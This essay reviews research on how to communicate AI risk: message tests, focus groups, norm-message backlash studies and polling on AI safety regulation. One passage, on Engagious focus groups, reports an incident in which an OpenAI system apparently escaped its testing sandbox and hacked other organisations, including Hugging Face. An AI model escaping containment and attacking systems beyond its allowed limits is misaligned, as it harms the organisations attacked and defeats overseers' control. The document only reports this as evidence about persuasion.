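*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives. Philip Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public interest in AI risk. He and his colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

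The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly selected messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so each message appeared about three times per person. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Making people choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, where respondents give almost everything high marks.

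However, the scores are only relative. Extinction would come last if it persuaded slightly fewer people than the other five themes, even if all six would lead thousands of people to contact Congress. It would also come last if it persuaded nobody or put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a control group that saw no message, measure anyone's views before and after, or record whether anyone took action. They asked people which messages would make them most likely to act, and people may be poor judges of that. In the team's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

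With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also give a whole theme a low score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that it came last in every group.

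The ranking still has some value, because campaigns often have only one sentence to catch someone's attention, and the test resembles that situation fairly well. But the ranking can't support the paper's stronger claim that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

#### The psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and such reminders may make them hold more firmly to their existing worldview. They underestimate exponential growth, so warnings that AI could improve very quickly sound unrealistic. They also engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

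All three ideas come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether any of them explains reactions to AI, and they call this part of their argument "inferential". To test whether people are avoiding thoughts of death, researchers could compare a message about extinction with one about an equally remote disaster that kills nobody, such as humanity permanently losing control of its governments. If avoidance is the problem, the second message should do better. To test the explanation about exponential growth, researchers could teach some participants how quickly repeated doubling adds up and see whether those participants find the warning more believable. They could test personal relevance by setting the same scenario in each participant's home town.

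*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for the theory because Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with influencing opinion and policy. They reply that nuclear destruction was not abstract in 1983, since everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered the Second World War. Their answer is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the third explanation. If reminders of death drove people away, the film should have failed no matter how familiar the danger was.

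Trippenbach and colleagues also cite data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. The comparison suggests that the death of an identifiable person attracts more attention than a warning, although the researchers concede that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict sustained action.

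#### Newer tests

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund described experiments that would randomly assign people to learn about different AI harms and count actions such as signing a petition. The resulting trial of 3,467 British adults came out in March 2026. By one account of the results, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

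Random assignment makes this a better test than asking people to rank slogans, and extinction came last again. The trial also casts doubt on the advice to lead with jobs, since environmental harms, which Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included, did far better. But an index score of 14 doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less likely to sign than reading nothing.

Focus groups offer more encouraging evidence for people who want to discuss catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, in July, the script argued that people should fear catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals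 found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident. An OpenAI system had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it during testing, and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" because catastrophic risks no longer sounded like speculation.

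If these reactions are typical, the main weakness of extinction messages may be that people don't find them plausible, which is easier to fix than a reluctance to think about death. People became more receptive when they heard about Hugging Face. If they had been avoiding the thought of dying, they should have become less receptive, because a more believable threat ought to be more frightening.

The rounds aren't directly comparable, because Engagious held them weeks apart and changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group. Focus groups like these are useful for finding arguments worth testing, but they can't show how much an argument would shift opinion in a whole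 country.

The two sides also tested different things. Trippenbach and colleagues tested extinction messages of about a sentence each, next to competing sentences about children and jobs. The script that Engagious recommends begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the Hugging Face incident, and only then mentions catastrophe and proposes laws. A campaigner could act on both results by opening with a familiar harm and raising extinction after describing a real incident.

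#### Whether it matters for policy

Participants in Engagious' first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of the specific proposals. So a campaign for testing may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity.

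A campaign to slow down AI development probably needs to inform people about catastrophic risks. A parent who worries about chatbots befriending her children can get what she wants from an age limit, and a worker who fears for his job may prefer retraining to safety audits. Neither has much reason to accept a delay to useful technology for everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They hope public anger about specific harms will lead to independent audits, testing and whistleblower protection, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but admit it might produce only symbolic bans or restrictions on children's use of chatbots. They compare the process to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda, though they describe the comparison as a rule of thumb rather than a prediction.

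### Has concern about loss of control collapsed?

Some opponents of extinction messages also claim that these messages are backfiring. They cite a fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years, and attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) doesn't support the claim of a two-year trend. It surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in June 2025, and a single survey can't show a two-year trend by itself. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same report, describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60%.

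Other polls give figures closer to 60% than to 36%. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of survey results, gives 61.6% agreement across 12 questions about superintelligence and loss of control, asked in ten countries. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 58% of 1,509 US adults said in the summer of 2025 that they were "very" or "extremely" concerned about the loss of human oversight. Including the 27% who were "somewhat" concerned raises the total to 85%. A change of wording or cut-off between two surveys could easily produce an apparent collapse, though it is only a guess that this explains the 36%.

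Steady concern offers little support for the information view either. Prominent people have warned the public about AI for years, but Trippenbach and colleagues find no strong evidence that worry about extinction has grown. However, these polls predate the Hugging Face incident, and a real event may raise concern more than another open letter would.

### When the information is that experts agree

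Campaigners can also tell people what experts think. The best-known example is the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Most voters can't evaluate a technical argument about AI, so the information that experts are worried gives them a good reason to take the risk more seriously. A message like this also conveys a social norm, because it tells people which opinion is common and respectable.

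A statistic about expert agreement can work both as evidence and as a social norm, and the balance depends on the audience and the wording. AI researchers are not a typical voter's peers, so she will mainly treat their agreement as evidence about the risk. For an engineer at an AI company, the same statistic describes her peers, and it might encourage her to raise a concern she already had. "Most experts think this could go badly wrong" describes what experts believe about the risk, while "most experts want outside audits" describes what they approve of.

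To find out which part does the work, researchers would have to vary the argument and the agreement separately. A simple design would randomly assign people to five groups:

| Group | Explains how AI could cause harm | Reports agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | 70% of AI experts want outside audits |
| 4 | Yes | 70% of AI experts want outside audits |
| 5 | No | 70% of the public want outside audits |

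Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of the argument alone, and comparing groups 1 and 3 shows the effect of the experts' agreement alone. If the experts' agreement adds nothing once people know the argument, group 4's opinions should be similar to group 2's. Participants in group 5 are told of the same level of agreement, but among people with no special knowledge. If their opinions shift as much as group 3's, expertise is not what persuades people. The researchers would also need to ask participants how dangerous they think AI is and what they think others approve of, since a norm could change the second answer without changing the first.

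The percentages in the table are invented. A real study would need either to use a measure that experts and the public support about equally or to tell participants afterwards that the numbers were made up. It would also have to be large, because estimating how much the effect of the argument depends on the experts' agreement takes about four times as many people as estimating either effect alone with the same precision.

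The AI studies above come close to this comparison but don't make it. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote some messages as warnings about a risk and others as appeals to consensus or to what other people are doing. For jobs and children, the warnings did better. That counts somewhat against norm messages, but the respondents were judging which message they found compelling, and people may not notice how much others' opinions influence them. Engagious replaced authority with an example, but also changed the rest of the script. Field's participants found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but none of them read the same arguments under an unknown writer's name.

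The choice of expert may matter too. The conservatives in Engagious' first round were unmoved by warnings about AI from people who sell it. Independent experts might be more persuasive, though perhaps not by much. In the survey that Axios reported, 55% of Americans trusted independent experts to ensure that AI has proper guardrails, compared with 50% for technology companies and 42% for federal agencies.

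A bigger problem is deciding what AI experts agree on. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also said that such risks are generally overstated, and his sample was small and mostly made up of people who chose to answer. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Campaigners could truthfully say that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, but if they claimed that most researchers expect one, opponents would quickly point out that this is false.

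## The case against norm campaigns, and the evidence of backlash

Even a truthful message about what other people think could do harm by taking attention away from laws, provoking the behaviour its sender wants to prevent, or pushing people to agree with something they have good reason to doubt. Most of the evidence for these worries comes from studies of energy use, climate policy and theft from a national park. One large experiment was about AI, but it tested political speeches, not norm messages.

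### Do small fixes weaken support for laws?

The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein, like many of their colleagues, spent years designing small interventions, often called nudges, to help people make better choices. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they argue that this work mistakenly encouraged an "i-frame", which treats social problems as the result of individual weaknesses. They would rather policymakers used an "s-frame", which looks at the system of rules, norms and institutions that people live in.

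Chater and Loewenstein compare companies that oppose regulation to slum landlords. A landlord whose tenants keep falling ill would much prefer advice that they wash their hands to a requirement that he install heating and sanitation. Chater and Loewenstein think public relations specialists have used this tactic for decades, promoting advice to individuals while lobbying against rules that work. An AI company could do the same by publishing tips on using chatbots responsibly while opposing an audit law.

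Nudges also tend to achieve little. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 trials by two large American nudge units, where the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals. But they worry more that nudges reduce support for more effective laws. People find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once. They also treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, so the more they blame careless users, the less they blame companies. And someone who has taken one step against a danger may feel less afraid and see less need for further steps. In Japan, households randomly chosen to report what they had done to save energy were then less supportive of a carbon tax.

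The economist Richard Thaler, who helped make nudges popular, remarked in 2017 that the only reference offered for the claim was an op-ed by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann and Emily Ho recall reading the op-ed and being puzzled by the lack of evidence. They and Loewenstein then ran six experiments.

Participants imagined that they could introduce a carbon tax. Some could only accept or reject it. Others could also introduce a nudge that signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and could choose both. In the first experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when the nudge was also available.

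The researchers ran another experiment to check whether people simply dislike introducing two policies at once. When participants could combine the tax with a nudge about retirement savings, support for the tax stayed at 44%. When they could choose the green energy nudge, it fell from 45% to 26%. People with policy experience reacted similarly. Among alumni of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 59% when they considered the nudge first.

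The size of the effect varied a lot between experiments, and all the choices were hypothetical. Chater and Loewenstein also cite a meta-analysis in which environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for environmental policy only slightly. Accurate information seems to be a simple remedy. In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72% did if they had also learned how little the nudge would cut emissions. Learning this didn't make them like the nudge any less. Ho told Carnegie Mellon University that governments can safely use nudges if they "set realistic expectations" about what the nudges will achieve.

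The obvious reply is that a campaign's message about an AI law doesn't compete with the law. The green energy nudge and the carbon tax were rival ways of cutting emissions, and the nudge looked less painful. To help pass an AI law, campaigners would tell people that 89% of US adults want independent review of powerful AI systems. That message isn't a less painful alternative to the review. Chater and Loewenstein might well approve, since they want behavioural scientists to work on changing systems.

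The objection is stronger against campaigns about voluntary behaviour. A voter who hears that most people check a chatbot's answers may conclude that careful users make regulation unnecessary. The message "Most AI companies already test their models" could be worse, because it suggests that someone has dealt with the problem. The voluntary accord that six technology executives signed in September 2026 might reduce support for binding rules in the same way. To test this, researchers could randomly divide participants into three equal groups and ask them all about compulsory audits. Beforehand, one group would hear about the accord, another would hear about it and be told that it has no legal force, and the third would hear nothing. If AI resembles climate policy, support should be lowest in the group that hears only about the accord.

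Campaigners also have limited time and money. Even if publicising polls does no harm, it uses money that an organisation could have spent on drafting a bill.

### Drifting towards the average

A norm message can also move some people in the wrong direction. The best-known example of this boomerang effect comes from *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007), a study of 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read each household's electricity meter and left two messages on its door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's energy use and the neighbourhood average. For half of the households, a researcher also drew a happy face if they had used less than average and a sad face if they had used more.

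| Household's earlier use | Message | kWh per day before | kWh per day a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 |

Schultz and colleagues concluded that people move towards the average whether they start above or below it. Households that learned they were using less energy than their neighbours started to use more, unless the message included a happy face to show that others approved.

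Every household received a message, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. A household that uses unusually little electricity one week will often use more the next, perhaps because someone has come back from holiday. This should affect both groups of low users equally, so the difference between them is more informative than the rise in either, but Schultz and colleagues tested each group's change separately. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference after a week, about 0.65 kWh per day, could easily be chance. Three weeks after the second message it was nearly 0.9 kWh per day, which is only just statistically significant. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests.

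The risk for AI depends on what the campaign is trying to change. This kind of boomerang effect can occur only when people can do more or less of something and some already do more than average, so it is unlikely with a yes-or-no question about an audit law. But if an AI company tells its engineers that the average team spends four hours on safety review before each release, a team that spends ten hours may decide it is doing too much. The company could reduce this risk by adding that it values longer reviews, or by not mentioning the average.

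### Advertising the wrong behaviour

In the litter experiments, people littered more where they could see that many others had. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) tested whether a sign could have a similar effect at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona. The park's own signs said that thefts of fossilised wood came to 14 tons a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". A visitor could easily read this as evidence that taking a small piece was normal.

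The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and put up one of four signs at the start of each path, rotating the signs over five weekends. Then they counted the missing pieces:

| Message on the sign | Share of marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
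| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 1.67% |

The sign about past thefts did worst, with 19 of 240 pieces taken, and the plain request not to take anything did best, with 5 of 300. These counts are small, and the statistical tests treated each piece as a separate case, though one family could have pocketed several. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could have been due to chance. The study also had no period without a sign, so it can't show that the sign about thefts caused more stealing than having no sign would have.

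The effect of a message about AI companies depends a lot on who hears it. Advocates of regulation often need to show that companies break their promises, because that is the main argument for a law. Voters who hear that most companies skip a safety test may well want a law, and they don't run safety tests that they could start skipping. But engineers who hear it learn that skipping the test is normal in their industry.

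### Feeling pushed

Reactance is resistance to pressure, so even a message that describes the right behaviour can provoke it. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. Ten years later, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders hung signs against graffiti in university toilets. A stern order in the name of a senior official attracted more graffiti than a polite request from a junior one.

A norm message such as "nine out of ten people agree" can sound like an instruction to agree. If so, the bluntest expressions of disapproval should provoke the most backlash. The evidence from the park and from San Marcos doesn't fit that prediction very well. The most successful sign in the park showed a thief's hand under a red prohibition symbol, and households that got a sad face reduced their energy use at least as much as those that saw only the average. Neither study measured how people felt,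 so some may have resented the message without affecting the average result much. Taking fossilised wood is also not a political issue for most people, so backlash may be less likely there than on a question that divides people politically.

Reactance is probably a bigger danger for messages that tell people what to think about a disputed law. To reduce this risk, a campaign could ask people whether they agree before it reports the majority view, or say openly that many people disagree. These are guesses, and testing them would require an experiment that compares neutral and pushy wordings of the same figure in messages about AI.

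### Whose norm is it?

People may also reject a norm because they dislike the group it comes from. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed that students' opinions of a welfare policy depended heavily on which party supposedly supported it. Liberal students favoured a strict policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives favoured a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups believed they were judging the policy on its merits.

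Opposing whatever the other party wants differs from following one's own party and is harder to prove, but campaigners should worry about both. If a conservative voter hears that "Americans" support AI audits and suspects that this means Democrats, a high percentage may only confirm her sense that the cause isn't for people like her. A figure for conservatives would be more relevant to her, but it would also have to be high.

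### Political speeches about AI

None of these studies concerns AI. Battiston and colleagues included an experiment on politicising AI in their survey on AI and automation, but its results are more complicated than the study's title suggests. According to the title, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", which sounds like direct evidence of backlash.

In October and November 2024, the team surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning them to read nothing or one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician warned of job losses, lower wages and benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Participants could not continue until they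 had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
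| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

Opinions moved in the expected direction. The pessimistic speech also made people much more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. But the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign a petition, which was 45% among people who read nothing, and the pessimistic speech didn't clearly change it.

The pessimistic speech, which was the closest to a warning about AI, didn't put people off. It increased their support for intervention but didn't make them more willing to sign anything, so a campaign that measured only opinions would have overestimated its success. The balanced speech, which mentioned the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, also increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign. Campaigners who add reassurance to sound reasonable may therefore get fewer signatures.

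The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign most clearly in the United States, by 5.1 points each. In Germany and Italy the falls were smaller and could have been due to chance. But Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the results don't show that only Americans react this way. Among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, the falls were roughly twice as large. That could mean attentive readers react more strongly, or just that attentive people differ in other ways.

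These figures also describe what people said they would do. Only 320 participants, about 3%, signed a petition on Change.org, and the researchers could not match those signatures to the speeches. About half of these signers signed the balanced petition and 12% the optimistic one. A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

There was little sign of reactance or group loyalty. The optimistic speech made pessimists less pessimistic, when it should have made them more so if they had resisted the message. The pessimistic and balanced speeches had most of their effect on optimists' concern about jobs. The reaction didn't differ significantly between left and right. However, the imaginary politician had no party, so participants had no obvious opponent to reject, and a real senator giving the same speech might get a very different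 response.

The speeches also didn't mention what other people think, so the study didn't test norm messages. Perceived norms may still have affected whether people signed. In the follow-up, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the other two to attract more signatures. Battiston and colleagues think this probably explains why the optimistic speech didn't lead more optimists to sign. If they are right, optimists about AI may hold back for the same reason that the quiet supporters of safety testing do. But the researchers asked about these expectations long after people had decided whether to sign, so the explanation is only a guess.

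### How AI becomes a partisan issue

A campaign for AI safety could reach more people and still lose votes in a legislature if it made the subject look like one party's cause. To study how issues become partisan, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*) surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

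At that time, 65% of the legislators surveyed thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom wanted something less formal. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so these figures are rough.

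Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn AI into a partisan fight: how legislators define the problem, which policy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing political debate the issue gets attached to. A 2019 Idaho law illustrates the first. The bill concerned software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial, and its supporters first said the software might be racially biased. After some legislators objected that no such bias existed, the sponsor, a Republican, argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. The legislature dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and passed the rest unanimously.

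In Illinois, the choice of policy had a similar effect. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, even though the amendment included no penalties.

The Colorado cases show that it matters who comes to support or oppose a bill. In 2021, insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing. Only two witnesses opposed it, including one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance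 bill voted for this one.

Jacobson and colleagues think vague language about AI's "risks", which legislators of both parties can accept, may help to get a first law passed. But they suspect that some of the resulting agreement is a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may see a weak law as a first step, while Republicans may see it as a way of avoiding a stronger one. A campaign that tells legislators both parties support regulating AI could therefore help pass a weak law without helping to pass a stronger one later. The study covers only laws that passed, so it may miss what stops other bills from passing.

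The AI industry has since become much better organised than it was in Colorado. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models.

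These events are not evidence that a norm campaign caused the opposition. None of the four triggers that Jacobson and colleagues describe is a message about what other people think, and Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his bill. Companies have a financial reason to fight costly rules whether or not anyone publicises a poll. A successful norm campaign might still alarm them into spending more. To test this, researchers would need to compare places with similar bills, some with a norm campaign and some without.

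Organised opponents can also respond to a norm campaign with their own polls, perhaps showing that most people want their country to lead in AI, which may be equally true. An experiment that shows people one message and then asks their opinion will probably overestimate how much that message will change opinions once opponents reply.

### When is a norm message honest?

A norm message may be wrong to send even if it works and provokes no one. A campaign can mislead people by choosing which poll to report. Repeating the same poll and reporting only the most favorable result wouldn't exaggerate support much. If opinion were evenly split, the best of 20 polls of 1,000 people each would typically show about 53%. The choice of question can make a far bigger difference. From Jacobson and colleagues' survey, one campaign could report that 65% of legislators want to start regulating AI now, and another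 that most Republican legislators don't want formal regulation. Both statements are accurate, but someone who hears only one will get the wrong idea.

A campaign can also invent support. Before their survey began, Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that participants wouldn't worry about being identifiable. They also cite evidence that a petition does better if it already has signatures. The number was small, but the petitions were on a public website, where any visitor could have mistaken the fake signatures for real ones. In Granovetter's model, 30 invented signers could bring in everyone who would sign once 30 others had.

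A false claim that most people support safety testing might come true if many people secretly want it and the claim brings them into the open. But a campaigner can't know that these people exist without asking them, and if she asks, she has a real figure to report instead of an invented one. If someone exposes the deception, people will also have a reason to doubt accurate polls.

Pressure on dissenters is harder to deal with, because even an accurate message can cause it. The majority can be wrong, and an engineer who thinks a proposed audit would miss the real danger may know something her colleagues don't. If a norm message embarrasses her into silence, they won't learn it. They may also start to think support is unanimous, which would replace one case of pluralistic ignorance with another.

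Supporters of norm campaigns can reply that silence puts pressure on people too. The voter who keeps quiet about safety testing already feels obliged to conform, and to a norm that doesn't exist. Telling her the truth gives her more freedom to decide. Nobody thinks it coercive to publish election results, though they also tell the losers that they are outnumbered. This is a good reply as long as the message is honest, which requires three things:

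- The figure is accurate. It comes from a real and reasonably representative survey, and similar polls don't contradict it. If the message reports a trend, the surveys behind it asked the same question each time.
- The sender discloses the question. "89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment" passes this test. "89% want AI regulated" doesn't, and "89% want to slow AI down" is simply false, since the poll result was about review.
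- The message names the group. "US adults" is clear, but "people" or "everyone" is not. A survey of those who attended a talk on AI risk describes the people in that room.

These conditions leave campaigners plenty of choice in what to say. In the Petrified Forest, "many past visitors have removed the wood" and "the vast majority have left it" could both have been true, since a small share of a very large number of visitors is still a lot of people. A campaigner who picks the statement that discourages theft isn't deceiving anyone if she would give the other statement to a visitor who asked.

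Even an honest report of majority support can expose dissenters in a small group. If a manager accurately tells a team of ten that nine of them support a new safety review, the team can fairly easily work out who the tenth person is. The manager could publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and ask for objections anonymously before announcing the majority view.

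## Do people misjudge how much support there is?

Correcting people's beliefs about public opinion makes sense only if those beliefs are wrong. To find out, a pollster has to ask people both whether they support a measure and how many others they think support it. In 2026, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether they support AI safety measures, but have hardly ever asked them to estimate other people's support. The best evidence on such estimates comes from climate policy.

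### How much support there is

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it. This is close to the 89% in Verasight's poll, even though Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The university ran the poll with its own schools of computing and business. Warnings about rogue AI agents shortly before the poll may have raised concern, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March.

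People agree less on broader questions about regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the research company SSRS to survey 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, which also publishes advice on political messages, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025.

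The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in online panels. Most questions made voters choose between two policies. In one, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation.

That report's title makes fairly clear which conclusion the institute favours, but a very different sponsor got a similar result. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm surveyed 1,002 randomly selected registered voters in May for Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation.

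Support is also high outside the United States. Social Europe (2026) describes a 2024–2025 academic survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. Support for an independent authority to regulate generative AI ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain.

### How much depends on the question

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how easily pollsters can change a result by changing the alternative they offer. It asked about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. Support for federal oversight was steadier, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

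Support for a pause is especially hard to measure. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause, just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People who are offered only a pause may accept it because it is the closest option to what they want. A message that most Americans want safety standards is therefore much better supported than one that most want a pause.

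Respondents also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 500 US adults, in which 50% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been thinking about. Of the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% saw a net benefit, compared with 62% of those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as whether a chatbot saves them time.

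The result suggests that a person can be content with her chatbot and still want a law regulating AI, and that someone who sees her colleagues happily using AI could easily misread them as opponents of regulation. Second Raven concludes in its newsletter that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. That goes too far, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to think about lost jobs.

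Party differences depend on the question too. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Democrats were much more likely to say so than Republicans. The gaps are smaller for most questions about specific safeguards:

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
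|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | about 60% | about 40% |
| Navigator Research | There should be more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Fox News | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% |
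| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | The government should formally review models before release | 64% | 66% |

A question about what the government has done so far is partly about President Trump, which may explain some of the difference. Safety standards are again the least risky subject for a campaigner who wants to tell Republicans what other Republicans think.

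### Why a popular measure can be a low priority

In the Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when Navigator Research asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, only 21% included AI, while 61% picked inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare.

These results are compatible. Someone who is asked only about AI can call it urgent without ranking it against other issues, but if she is asked to list five issues, she has to leave others out. If she worries most about rent, medical bills, schools, crime and taxes, AI will not be on her list even if she strongly wants safety tests. A politician who votes against the tests may then not lose her vote.

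The share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September, and by October AI had caught up with crime and taxes. Low salience may make public opinion harder to judge, since people who seldom discuss AI laws have few chances to learn what their friends think of those laws.

### What people think others think about AI

No published survey appears to have measured both how much people support AI regulation, a pause or safety testing and how much they think others do. The claim that people underestimate support for these measures is therefore untested.

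Some studies come close to testing this. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI. Many more were highly concerned about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). But both figures measure participants' own concern, and the study reports no question about how concerned they thought others were.

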